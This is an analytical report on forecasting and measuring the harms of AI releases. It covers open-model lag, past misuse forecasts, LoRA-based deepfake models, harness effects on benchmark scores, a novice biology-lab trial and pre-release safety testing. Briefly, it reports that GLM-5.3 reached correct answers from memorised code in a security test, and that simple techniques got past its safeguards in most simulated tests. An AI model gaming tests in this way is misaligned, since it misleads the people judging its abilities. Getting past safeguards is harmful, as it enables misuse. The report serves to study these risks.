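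An open model that matches a closed model's benchmark score may also be less useful in practice. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's four-month lag, the real lag would be nearer eight months. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. In one test by the security company Irregular, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that the company examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that relies on a memorised attack may be much less useful against a new target. But closed models also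 used memorised code, so it isn't clear how much this changes the comparison.

An open model can be more useful to attackers than its score suggests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. An attacker whom closed models would refuse therefore gains more from an equivalent open model than a defender who could already use the closed ones.

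Defenders need time to get fixes installed even after they have the model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A five-month head start is therefore much less useful to a hospital that takes four months to update its computers than to a browser maker that can update its users within days.

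## Forecasts of impact compared with what followed

A laboratory deciding whether to withhold a model for five months has to forecast whether people would do enough harm with it in that time to justify the delay. One way to test such forecasts is to compare past ones with what happened.

### What a fair check needs

A warning that criminals could misuse a technology can never be proved wrong, because it does not say when they will do so. A forecast can be checked only if it gives a date and an outcome that people who disagree about AI would all recognise.

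Judging a forecast also requires other predictions to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute has scored the 38 questions that now have answers. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, so a good score on those questions doesn't show that a method can predict a catastrophe.

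Forecasts of harm are also hard to judge because people may act on them. If a warning leads banks to improve their security and the predicted fraud never comes, the warning was useful even though it looks false. But any failed warning could be defended this way, so the defense needs evidence that somebody took precautions and that they were strong enough to prevent the harm.

### Three predictions from 2018

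*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered how attackers might use AI that already existed or was plausible within five years (by February 2023). Its 26 authors listed 19 kinds of attack, and expected AI to expand existing threats and introduce new ones if nobody developed adequate defences. They also said that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some were already happening on a small scale. It is therefore a little unfair to score the scenarios as forecasts, though picking three that resemble later events would somewhat overstate how accurate they were.

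Spear phishing means tricking someone with a message that looks trustworthy and is tailored to them. Brundage and colleagues described attackers using victims' online information to "automatically generate custom malicious websites/emails/links they would be likely to click on." They reasoned that tailored messages work better than generic ones but take skilled labour, which AI could replace. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on a link.

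The forecast was right about the direction of change. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI to generate material for scams and fraud, and that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyber operations. The timing was also about right, since ChatGPT made fluent, personalised writing available to almost anyone in November 2022, three months before the five years were up. We can't judge the scale. Brundage and colleagues suggested watching for spear phishing to become a larger share of all phishing, but a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, and Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-assisted crime is remain limited.

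A more precise forecast from that period specified both an outcome and a date. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of people at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can score this forecast with confidence either, because attackers could have used AI without anyone noticing.

Brundage and colleagues predicted this use of synthetic media: "Highly realistic videos are made of state leaders seeming to make inflammatory comments". Within five years of the prediction, in March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and people quickly recognised it as fake. A more convincing fake followed in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call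 with what looked like his colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might eventually impersonate people on video calls, though they gave no date.

The forecasts were less accurate about who would suffer. The video scenario was about state leaders, so anyone using it to decide whom to protect would have started with politicians. But the misuse that Bengio and colleagues list includes scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, whose victims are often private individuals.

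Lastly, Brundage and colleagues described attackers using records of past software flaws to "speed up the discovery of new vulnerabilities" and to write programs that exploit them. Their timing was wrong. In November 2024, 21 months after the five years ended, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and said it believed this was the first public example of its kind. By 2026 progress was much faster, and defenders had used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. A reviewer could have called the prediction exaggerated in 2023 but not in 2026.

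It is still unclear how much harm automated discovery has done. To illustrate the prediction, Brundage and colleagues imagined criminals using it to infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay ransoms. Nothing on that scale appears to have happened. In their scenario, large companies get the new methods first and criminal groups adopt them "after a year or two." In fact, an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview after four or five months, though we don't know how quickly criminals learned to use it.

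| Prediction | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | Right | About right | Unknown, because nobody can count the attacks that use AI |
| Fabricated video of leaders | Right about the method, less so about the victims | Crude fakes on time, convincing ones about a year late | Unknown |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Right | Nearly two years late | Large by 2026 for discovery, unclear for attacks |

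The 2018 report got the direction right three times, but someone who simply extended existing trends would have done so too. By 2018 companies already sold tools that used machine learning to predict whether a program contained a flaw, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest between programs that attacked one another. Testing whether the report did better than extending trends would require scoring all 19 scenarios under rules fixed in advance, including the ones about swarms of drones and terrorists repurposing delivery vehicles.

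### The NeurIPS impact statements

A larger set of predictions comes from NeurIPS, an AI conference that required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by saying the requirement did not apply. The share was 25% for theoretical papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

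Ashurst and colleagues also counted words related to "positive" and "negative", and found 4.6 positive words per statement and 3.6 negative ones. They admit that this measure is crude, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 broader impact statements and recorded what each one covered.

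| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6.3% |
| Media, chiefly misinformation | 6% |

Some authors omitted negative consequences altogether, and others wrote only about technical progress. Almost two-thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but only 10.3% mentioned when, and those rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. Most of the statements therefore give no date by which to check them.

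Some forecasts were too general to be wrong. One team wrote that any method of its type could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception." Other forecasts could be wrong but are hard to check. A computer graphics team thought its progress might reduce work for artists who produce photorealistic effects by hand, but it didn't say how much work or by when, so the forecast can't be tested. Another team argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse a technology that was already available to all. Testing that would require knowing how much misuse the method itself added, which nobody can observe directly.

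NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Its new checklist asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. Any discussion now counted towards the length limit, though authors got an extra page. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of how researchers in that field write about ethics, criticises the change, arguing that a long checklist makes the exercise seem bureaucratic and that readers of the papers never see it.

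No known study compares the 2020 statements with later events, so nobody has grounds to call them either accurate or useless as forecasts. A statement's length and tone are evidence of effort, but a short statement may still be right. The closest research is about how the process affects authors and papers. For example, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examines how reviewers' ethics flags affect resubmitted papers.

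Researchers could compare impact statements with what followed by recording what people later did with each paper, then asking judges to match the statements to these records without being told which belong together. If a statement fits its own paper's record no better than that of another paper in the same field, its author predicted the future of the field rather than the effect of the paper. Such a prediction would still be useful, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to publish a particular paper.

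### From computer vision to surveillance patents

Finding out what people did with thousands of papers is the laborious part of comparing forecasts with outcomes. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues attempted this for computer vision, software that interprets images, in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025). They analysed three decades of papers from a leading conference and the patents that cited them, more than 40,000 documents in all. The number of papers linked to patents for surveillance technology rose about fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

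That is good evidence that this research was often applied to surveillance, but a patent may cite a paper only as background, and many patents never become products. Computer vision also grew a great deal over the period, so the number of papers linked to surveillance would probably have risen even if their share had stayed the same. On the other hand, a study of patents would miss any police force or company that used a published method without patenting anything.

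Tracing influence backwards also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 papers lead to a surveillance patent. Of those 1,000, 900 describe a way to detect people, but so do 6,000 of the other 9,000. A reviewer who treated this as a warning sign would flag 6,900 papers, and only 13% of them would lead to a surveillance patent, compared with about 10% of papers flagged at random. The sign is a weak predictor, although it seems obvious in hindsight because it was present in 90% of the papers that led to a patent.

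The field's uses may have been much easier to predict than those of any one paper. Anyone who saw researchers working with surveillance footage such as DukeMTMC could guess who might want the technology, without knowing which papers would end up in a patent.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts that give probabilities are easier to score. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

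The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's model o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. Most participants in the study hadn't expected AI to do this until after 2030, and participants associated the capability with a fivefold increase in risk.

The 1.5% is easy to misread as a revised estimate. The experts gave it in answer to a hypothetical question, before anyone had told them about o3. If one person held both views, and *p* was the chance they gave to the capability arriving in time, then:

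0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × (risk without the capability)

The risk without the capability can't be below zero, so *p* can't be above 20%, though group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly. When the capability arrives, this person should raise their estimate to 1.5%, unless they have also learned something else from its early arrival, for example that the test is a poorer guide to danger than they thought.

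A later survey suggests that forecasters as a group did not raise their estimate in this way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, several months after the o3 result. Their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the slightly broader definition included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own earlier answer.

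That survey's main purpose was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three of the main tasks.

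| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to help a lot, but the trial found no significant difference. Predicting no difference would have been more accurate. However, the success rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the most about laboratory work, but Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from this because there were only 17 of them.

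When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

### Errors about capability and errors about harm

These forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but it reached that level that month. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average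 probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These four errors aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong about all of them.

Raising every forecast about AI to correct for this would have improved the predictions of test scores but worsened those of the laboratory trial. People also don't always underestimate scores and overestimate practical effects. In a post from Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster reported that the predictions they had registered in December 2024 for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

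The estimates of harm are for 2028, so they remain untested, and even that year's outcome may settle very little. A year without an outbreak is 99.7% likely if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%, so it would hardly favour either estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take almost 250 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A single outbreak would be much more informative.

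Precautions make the result even harder to interpret. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies take these measures and no outbreak follows, supporters and critics will disagree about whether the measures worked or the risk was never high.

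In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the questions with known answers and beliefs about long-term risk, so the best short-term forecasters can't be assumed to be the best judges of long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

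### How much of the impact is predictable

The general kinds of misuse that follow from research can sometimes be predicted. In 2018, people described AI-written phishing, fake video and automated searches for software flaws, and all three arrived. OpenAI also warned of fake news and impersonation when it announced GPT-2 in 2019.

The success of Brundage and colleagues' forecasts is real but modest, because a long list of possible misuses will contain some that happen, and several of these had already begun. They considered only deliberate attacks and left out accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment, so their record doesn't show whether people can foresee those.

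The kind of harm is easiest to predict when it resembles something that has already happened. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that rely on this. One of them, Farsight, takes a description of a planned AI application and finds reports of past incidents involving similar ones. Genus and Stirling draw a similar idea from Collingridge's work, that knowing about a class of decisions can prevent some large mistakes. Such tools may remind a designer of a harm he would have overlooked, but he can't work out from incident reports how often it will occur, because nobody reports the uses that went well.

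Forecasts of when effects would appear were much less reliable. Automated tools became useful for finding software flaws nearly two years after the period that Brundage and colleagues considered, while AI matched virologists on a test about five years before most forecasters expected. The victims of fake video were often not the people described in the scenario. We often can't measure the size of an effect even afterwards, so forecasters have little chance to improve their estimates of it.

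A laboratory that wants to calculate whether to publish a model needs to estimate how much harm the model would do. In the earlier worked example, doubling the harm was enough to make immediate publication not worth the risk. Knowing that the model could help with fraud isn't enough to make that estimate.

Some decisions can be made without a precise forecast. In 2018, a bank that read about software that copies people's voices had good reason to stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. It didn't have to know when the first fraud would happen or how much its customers would lose, because calling a customer back on a known number costs very little.

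## How tools, skills and users change the effect of a release

Forecasts of a release's impact go wrong partly because the impact usually depends on what tools and skills its users have. A model with a dangerous ability may do little harm if its users lack some skill or equipment, and research that looks harmless may do a lot of harm once somebody else publishes a tool that can be used with it. So knowing exactly what a work can do on the day it comes out isn't enough to predict its effects.

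### Low-rank adaptation and deepfakes

In June 2021, *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to retrain large language models. Ordinary retraining changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation leaves them alone and learns a small correction to add to them:

new weights = W + (B × A)

Here W is a block of the original weights, and B and A are much thinner blocks whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, the paper reports 10,000 times fewer numbers to train and a threefold cut in memory. The researchers tested the method on language models and published their code.

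The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, with weights that anyone could download. Other people then applied low-rank adaptation to image models. This let users teach a model what a particular person looks like and share the change to its weights as a small file.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They treated these as deepfake models, meaning models for producing realistic fake images of identifiable people. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads, and 80% had a tag for low-rank adaptation. Some makers said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Not all of the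 people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Downloads are a loose measure of harm, because one download could lead to no images or to thousands. The count also leaves out models that people shared privately. Still, many people clearly wanted these models and could get them easily until Civitai banned them in 2025. Users then moved thousands of them to another site.

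The researchers who published low-rank adaptation could hardly have predicted its use for deepfakes. They could have guessed that cheap retraining would help people adapt models for bad purposes as well as good ones. But to foresee the deepfakes, they would also have had to predict that the method would work on image models, that somebody would publish the weights of a good one, and that a popular site would host the results. Even if they had given each of these a 50% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would have been only 1 in 8.

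NeurIPS doesn't ask authors to foresee how their work might be combined with other tools. Under its checklist, as reprinted in the image-generation paper *UltraDiff* (2026), authors may reasonably mention deepfakes if their work improves image generators, but they need not mention that a generic training algorithm could help people build deepfake generators faster. Low-rank adaptation is much closer to the generic algorithm. The rule is fair to individual authors, but it means a complementary method can pass review without anyone discussing what it might be combined with.

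The researchers behind Stable Diffusion had more information, and could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed but not its scale. The paper that describes its method, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), cites an article on deepfakes and free speech. Low-rank adaptation had also been public for more than a year when the weights came out. But the researchers would have struggled to foresee how cheap it would become to make a model of one chosen person, since Hawkins and colleagues say that retraining image models of this type had been expensive and hard to control.

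By August 2024, when Black Forest Labs published a newer image model called Flux, Civitai had been publicly hosting celebrity models for almost two years, so the company could have seen how people would use Flux. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads jumped that month and reached nearly 2,400 in December. Of the Flux adaptations from December that they examined, 44% were for making deepfakes. Uploads were already growing, so the timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the whole increase.

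When two releases complement each other, their marginal effects can add up to more than the total, so they can't be treated as shares of the deepfakes each release caused. Suppose people would make 1,000 deepfake models if they had both open weights and cheap retraining, 100 if they had only the weights, and none if they had only cheap retraining. The marginal effect of cheap retraining is then 900 and that of the weights is 1,000, which adds up to 1,900 even though there are only 1,000 models. Before anyone had published the weights, the marginal effect of cheap retraining was zero. An assessment of cheap retraining made in 2021 could therefore have been right at the time and badly wrong two years later, although the method hadn't changed.

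A release has less effect when substitutes are available. About 6,900 of the Civitai models had no tag for low-rank adaptation, so their makers either used another method or left off the tag. If another method would have worked nearly as well, *LoRA* made less difference than its popularity suggests.

### Better tools and prompting

People can also get more out of a model after its release without retraining it much, or at all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways of doing this:

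- giving a model tools, such as a web browser
- writing better prompts
- building a program around the model that organises its work
- generating many answers and choosing the best
- producing better data for a small amount of further training

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each one into the extra computing that would have achieved the same result during training:

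compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from an improvement is the computing needed to train an unimproved model to the same score, divided by the computing that went into training the model that was improved. For example, researchers taught a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. Its gain on those tests was more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% of the original computing.

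Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Many organisations that could never have trained such a model could afford to improve it. Some techniques need no extra training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, though each answer took about ten times as much computing.

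These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, and those papers may have featured the tests where the techniques worked best. Many of the gains apply to only one type of task, and it was unclear how far they would add up when people combined techniques. The figures are also out of date, because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a user who asks for it today should expect a much smaller improvement. But the study's advice to start precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level still makes sense.

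### One model, two scores

The program around a model can still matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported on 3 September that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one surrounding program and 99.9% with another.

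A harness is a program that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. In the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

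| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

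OpenAI had already seen something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score.

Comparisons between models can be misleading if they ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a big improvement, at about 55 points, but it is 37 points smaller than the one implied by those reports.

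ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same help. But someone deciding on a release needs to know what users will be able to do, which depends on the best harness they can get. Users may not have to build that harness themselves. In a third harness that let Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. A harness may matter much less for other work, since these games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real projects often lack.

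### Novices in a laboratory

Users' skills can limit a capable model's effect even when they have good access to it. The best evidence of this in biology is the Active Site trial, whose results biosecurity forecasters had tried to predict (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The laboratory was fully equipped and no safety classifiers blocked the AI models' answers, but 5.2% of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 without it.

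The participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used as a laboratory tool. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with AI either greatly reducing novices' chances or more than doubling them.

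The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results from the separate tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The team also divided the main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

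The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. An experienced biologist might have noticed these mistakes, but novices often lacked the knowledge to. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

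None of this proves that releasing such models is safe. The combined analysis estimated that people with AI were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 similar people would succeed without AI, anywhere from about 46 to 155 could plausibly succeed with it. The upper figure would matter a lot if even a few of those people meant harm. Experienced people, who can spot a model's mistakes, might also benefit more than novices did.

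The trial also tested old models. Participants mostly used models older than GPT-5, which arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the end. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because it provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to join the steps into a single project.

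### From written code to software people use

In the trial, help with growing cells did little for someone who then failed to assemble the DNA. Software development also proceeds in stages, and far more people have used AI for it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of their work and of when they adopted AI tools.

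The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code under supervision; and autonomous agents, which can complete a task alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program). The effects of the first two generations, measured separately about five to seven months after adoption, shrank similarly from commits to projects to releases.

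| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Proposed changes sent for review | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The likely reason is that people still have to do the later work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to the autocomplete results. If one stage's output rises by a factor of *A*, and people put no more effort into the next stage, its output rises by a factor of:

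(0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If *A* is 2, this comes to 1.43, so doubling the amount of code increases the next stage's output by only 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase it by just 59%. The model has six stages, and by the last one, releases, the increase would be about 9%. The model is very simplified, but it shows how AI could speed up one part of a job enormously and have only a small effect on the result.

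The effect shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the coding agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the apps released in 2025 received about as many total ratings in their first three months as those released in 2024. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps stayed roughly level, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

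Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people just didn't find them. They also had no data on software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits might be larger. Still, a forecast that useful software would grow by 180% along with coding activity would have been very wrong.

Harmful effects may not shrink as much, because an attack on a computer system needs only one unprotected target, while an app needs users to choose it. The gap between coding activity and finished software may also narrow as people hand later stages, such as reviewing and testing, over to AI. Interactive agents already increased releases more than autocomplete did, partly because they help with more than writing code.

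### What trials and field studies can establish

The laboratory trial and the GitHub study have nearly opposite strengths. Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from access to AI. To limit other influences, they blocked email and messaging, banned study outside the sessions and fixed the length of the trial. A novice outside the trial could ask a friend, take another six months or pay somebody to do the hardest step. The trial therefore gives a clear result, but for conditions that nobody outside it will face.

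Developers in the GitHub study could change how they worked, and their tools improved during the study. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code soon after its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. A trial that gave everyone a fixed model for eight weeks would not have measured this increase.

Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as they start a busy project. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer with a similarly active one from the year before. They applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, while adopters of interactive agents made 109% more. Even if busy periods caused the whole Docker effect, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase for agents. The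 study's estimate for autocomplete, 36%, is also fairly close to the 26% from earlier field experiments.

Other studies have reached very different results. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. Another observational study, described in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), used a classifier to find AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had raised code contributions by 3.6%. These studies differ in whom they observed, how they identified AI use and what they counted as output, so the figures don't directly contradict one another. But treating any one of them as the general effect of AI on programming could be badly misleading.

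The count of uploaded deepfake models doesn't show how many models people would have made with something else if Stable Diffusion hadn't been released. The weights became available to everyone at once, which left no comparison group. Developers, however, adopted AI tools at different times, so researchers could compare those who had adopted them with those who hadn't yet.

Researchers studying skill could get some of the benefits of both designs by repeating a trial with the same tasks whenever much better models appear. They could give one group the new models, another the old ones and a third only the internet, to separate improvements in the models from improvements in people's ability to use them. Repeating the trial would be expensive, and with success rates as low as those in the 2025 trial, each group would need many more than 77 people.

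## Pre-deployment tests scored after release

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so before a release companies mostly test the model by itself. They give it a set of prompts, and people or another model grade its replies. Companies can use the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave once the public is using it. A company that hosts the model can later check that forecast against real conversations, and OpenAI published such a comparison in July 2026.

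### What a test samples

Every test uses a sample of the things people might ask a model to do. Someone looking for the worst a model can do will pick prompts that are likely to provoke a failure. But the share of those prompts that provoke one isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often people send each kind of request:

failure rate in use = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of requests × failure rate)

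Suppose one request in 10,000 is hard, and a model fails on 10% of hard requests and on 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Each kind then contributes about 1 failure per 100,000 requests, so the overall failure rate in use is about 2 per 100,000. On a test of only hard requests, the model would fail 10% of the time. If a new model failed on 5% of hard requests and 3 in 100,000 ordinary ones, the failure rate on the test would halve, but the rate in use would rise to about 3.5 per 100,000.

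OpenAI tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the test results with the same models' behavior in ChatGPT. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of these prompts on which the model helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, every model had a 0% failure rate on the test, yet GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies.

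Hard prompts are still the right way to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because one success proves that it can, but they are poor for estimating how often it will. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns against relying on multiple-choice questions alone.

### Deployment simulation

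Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried using a sample of ordinary conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
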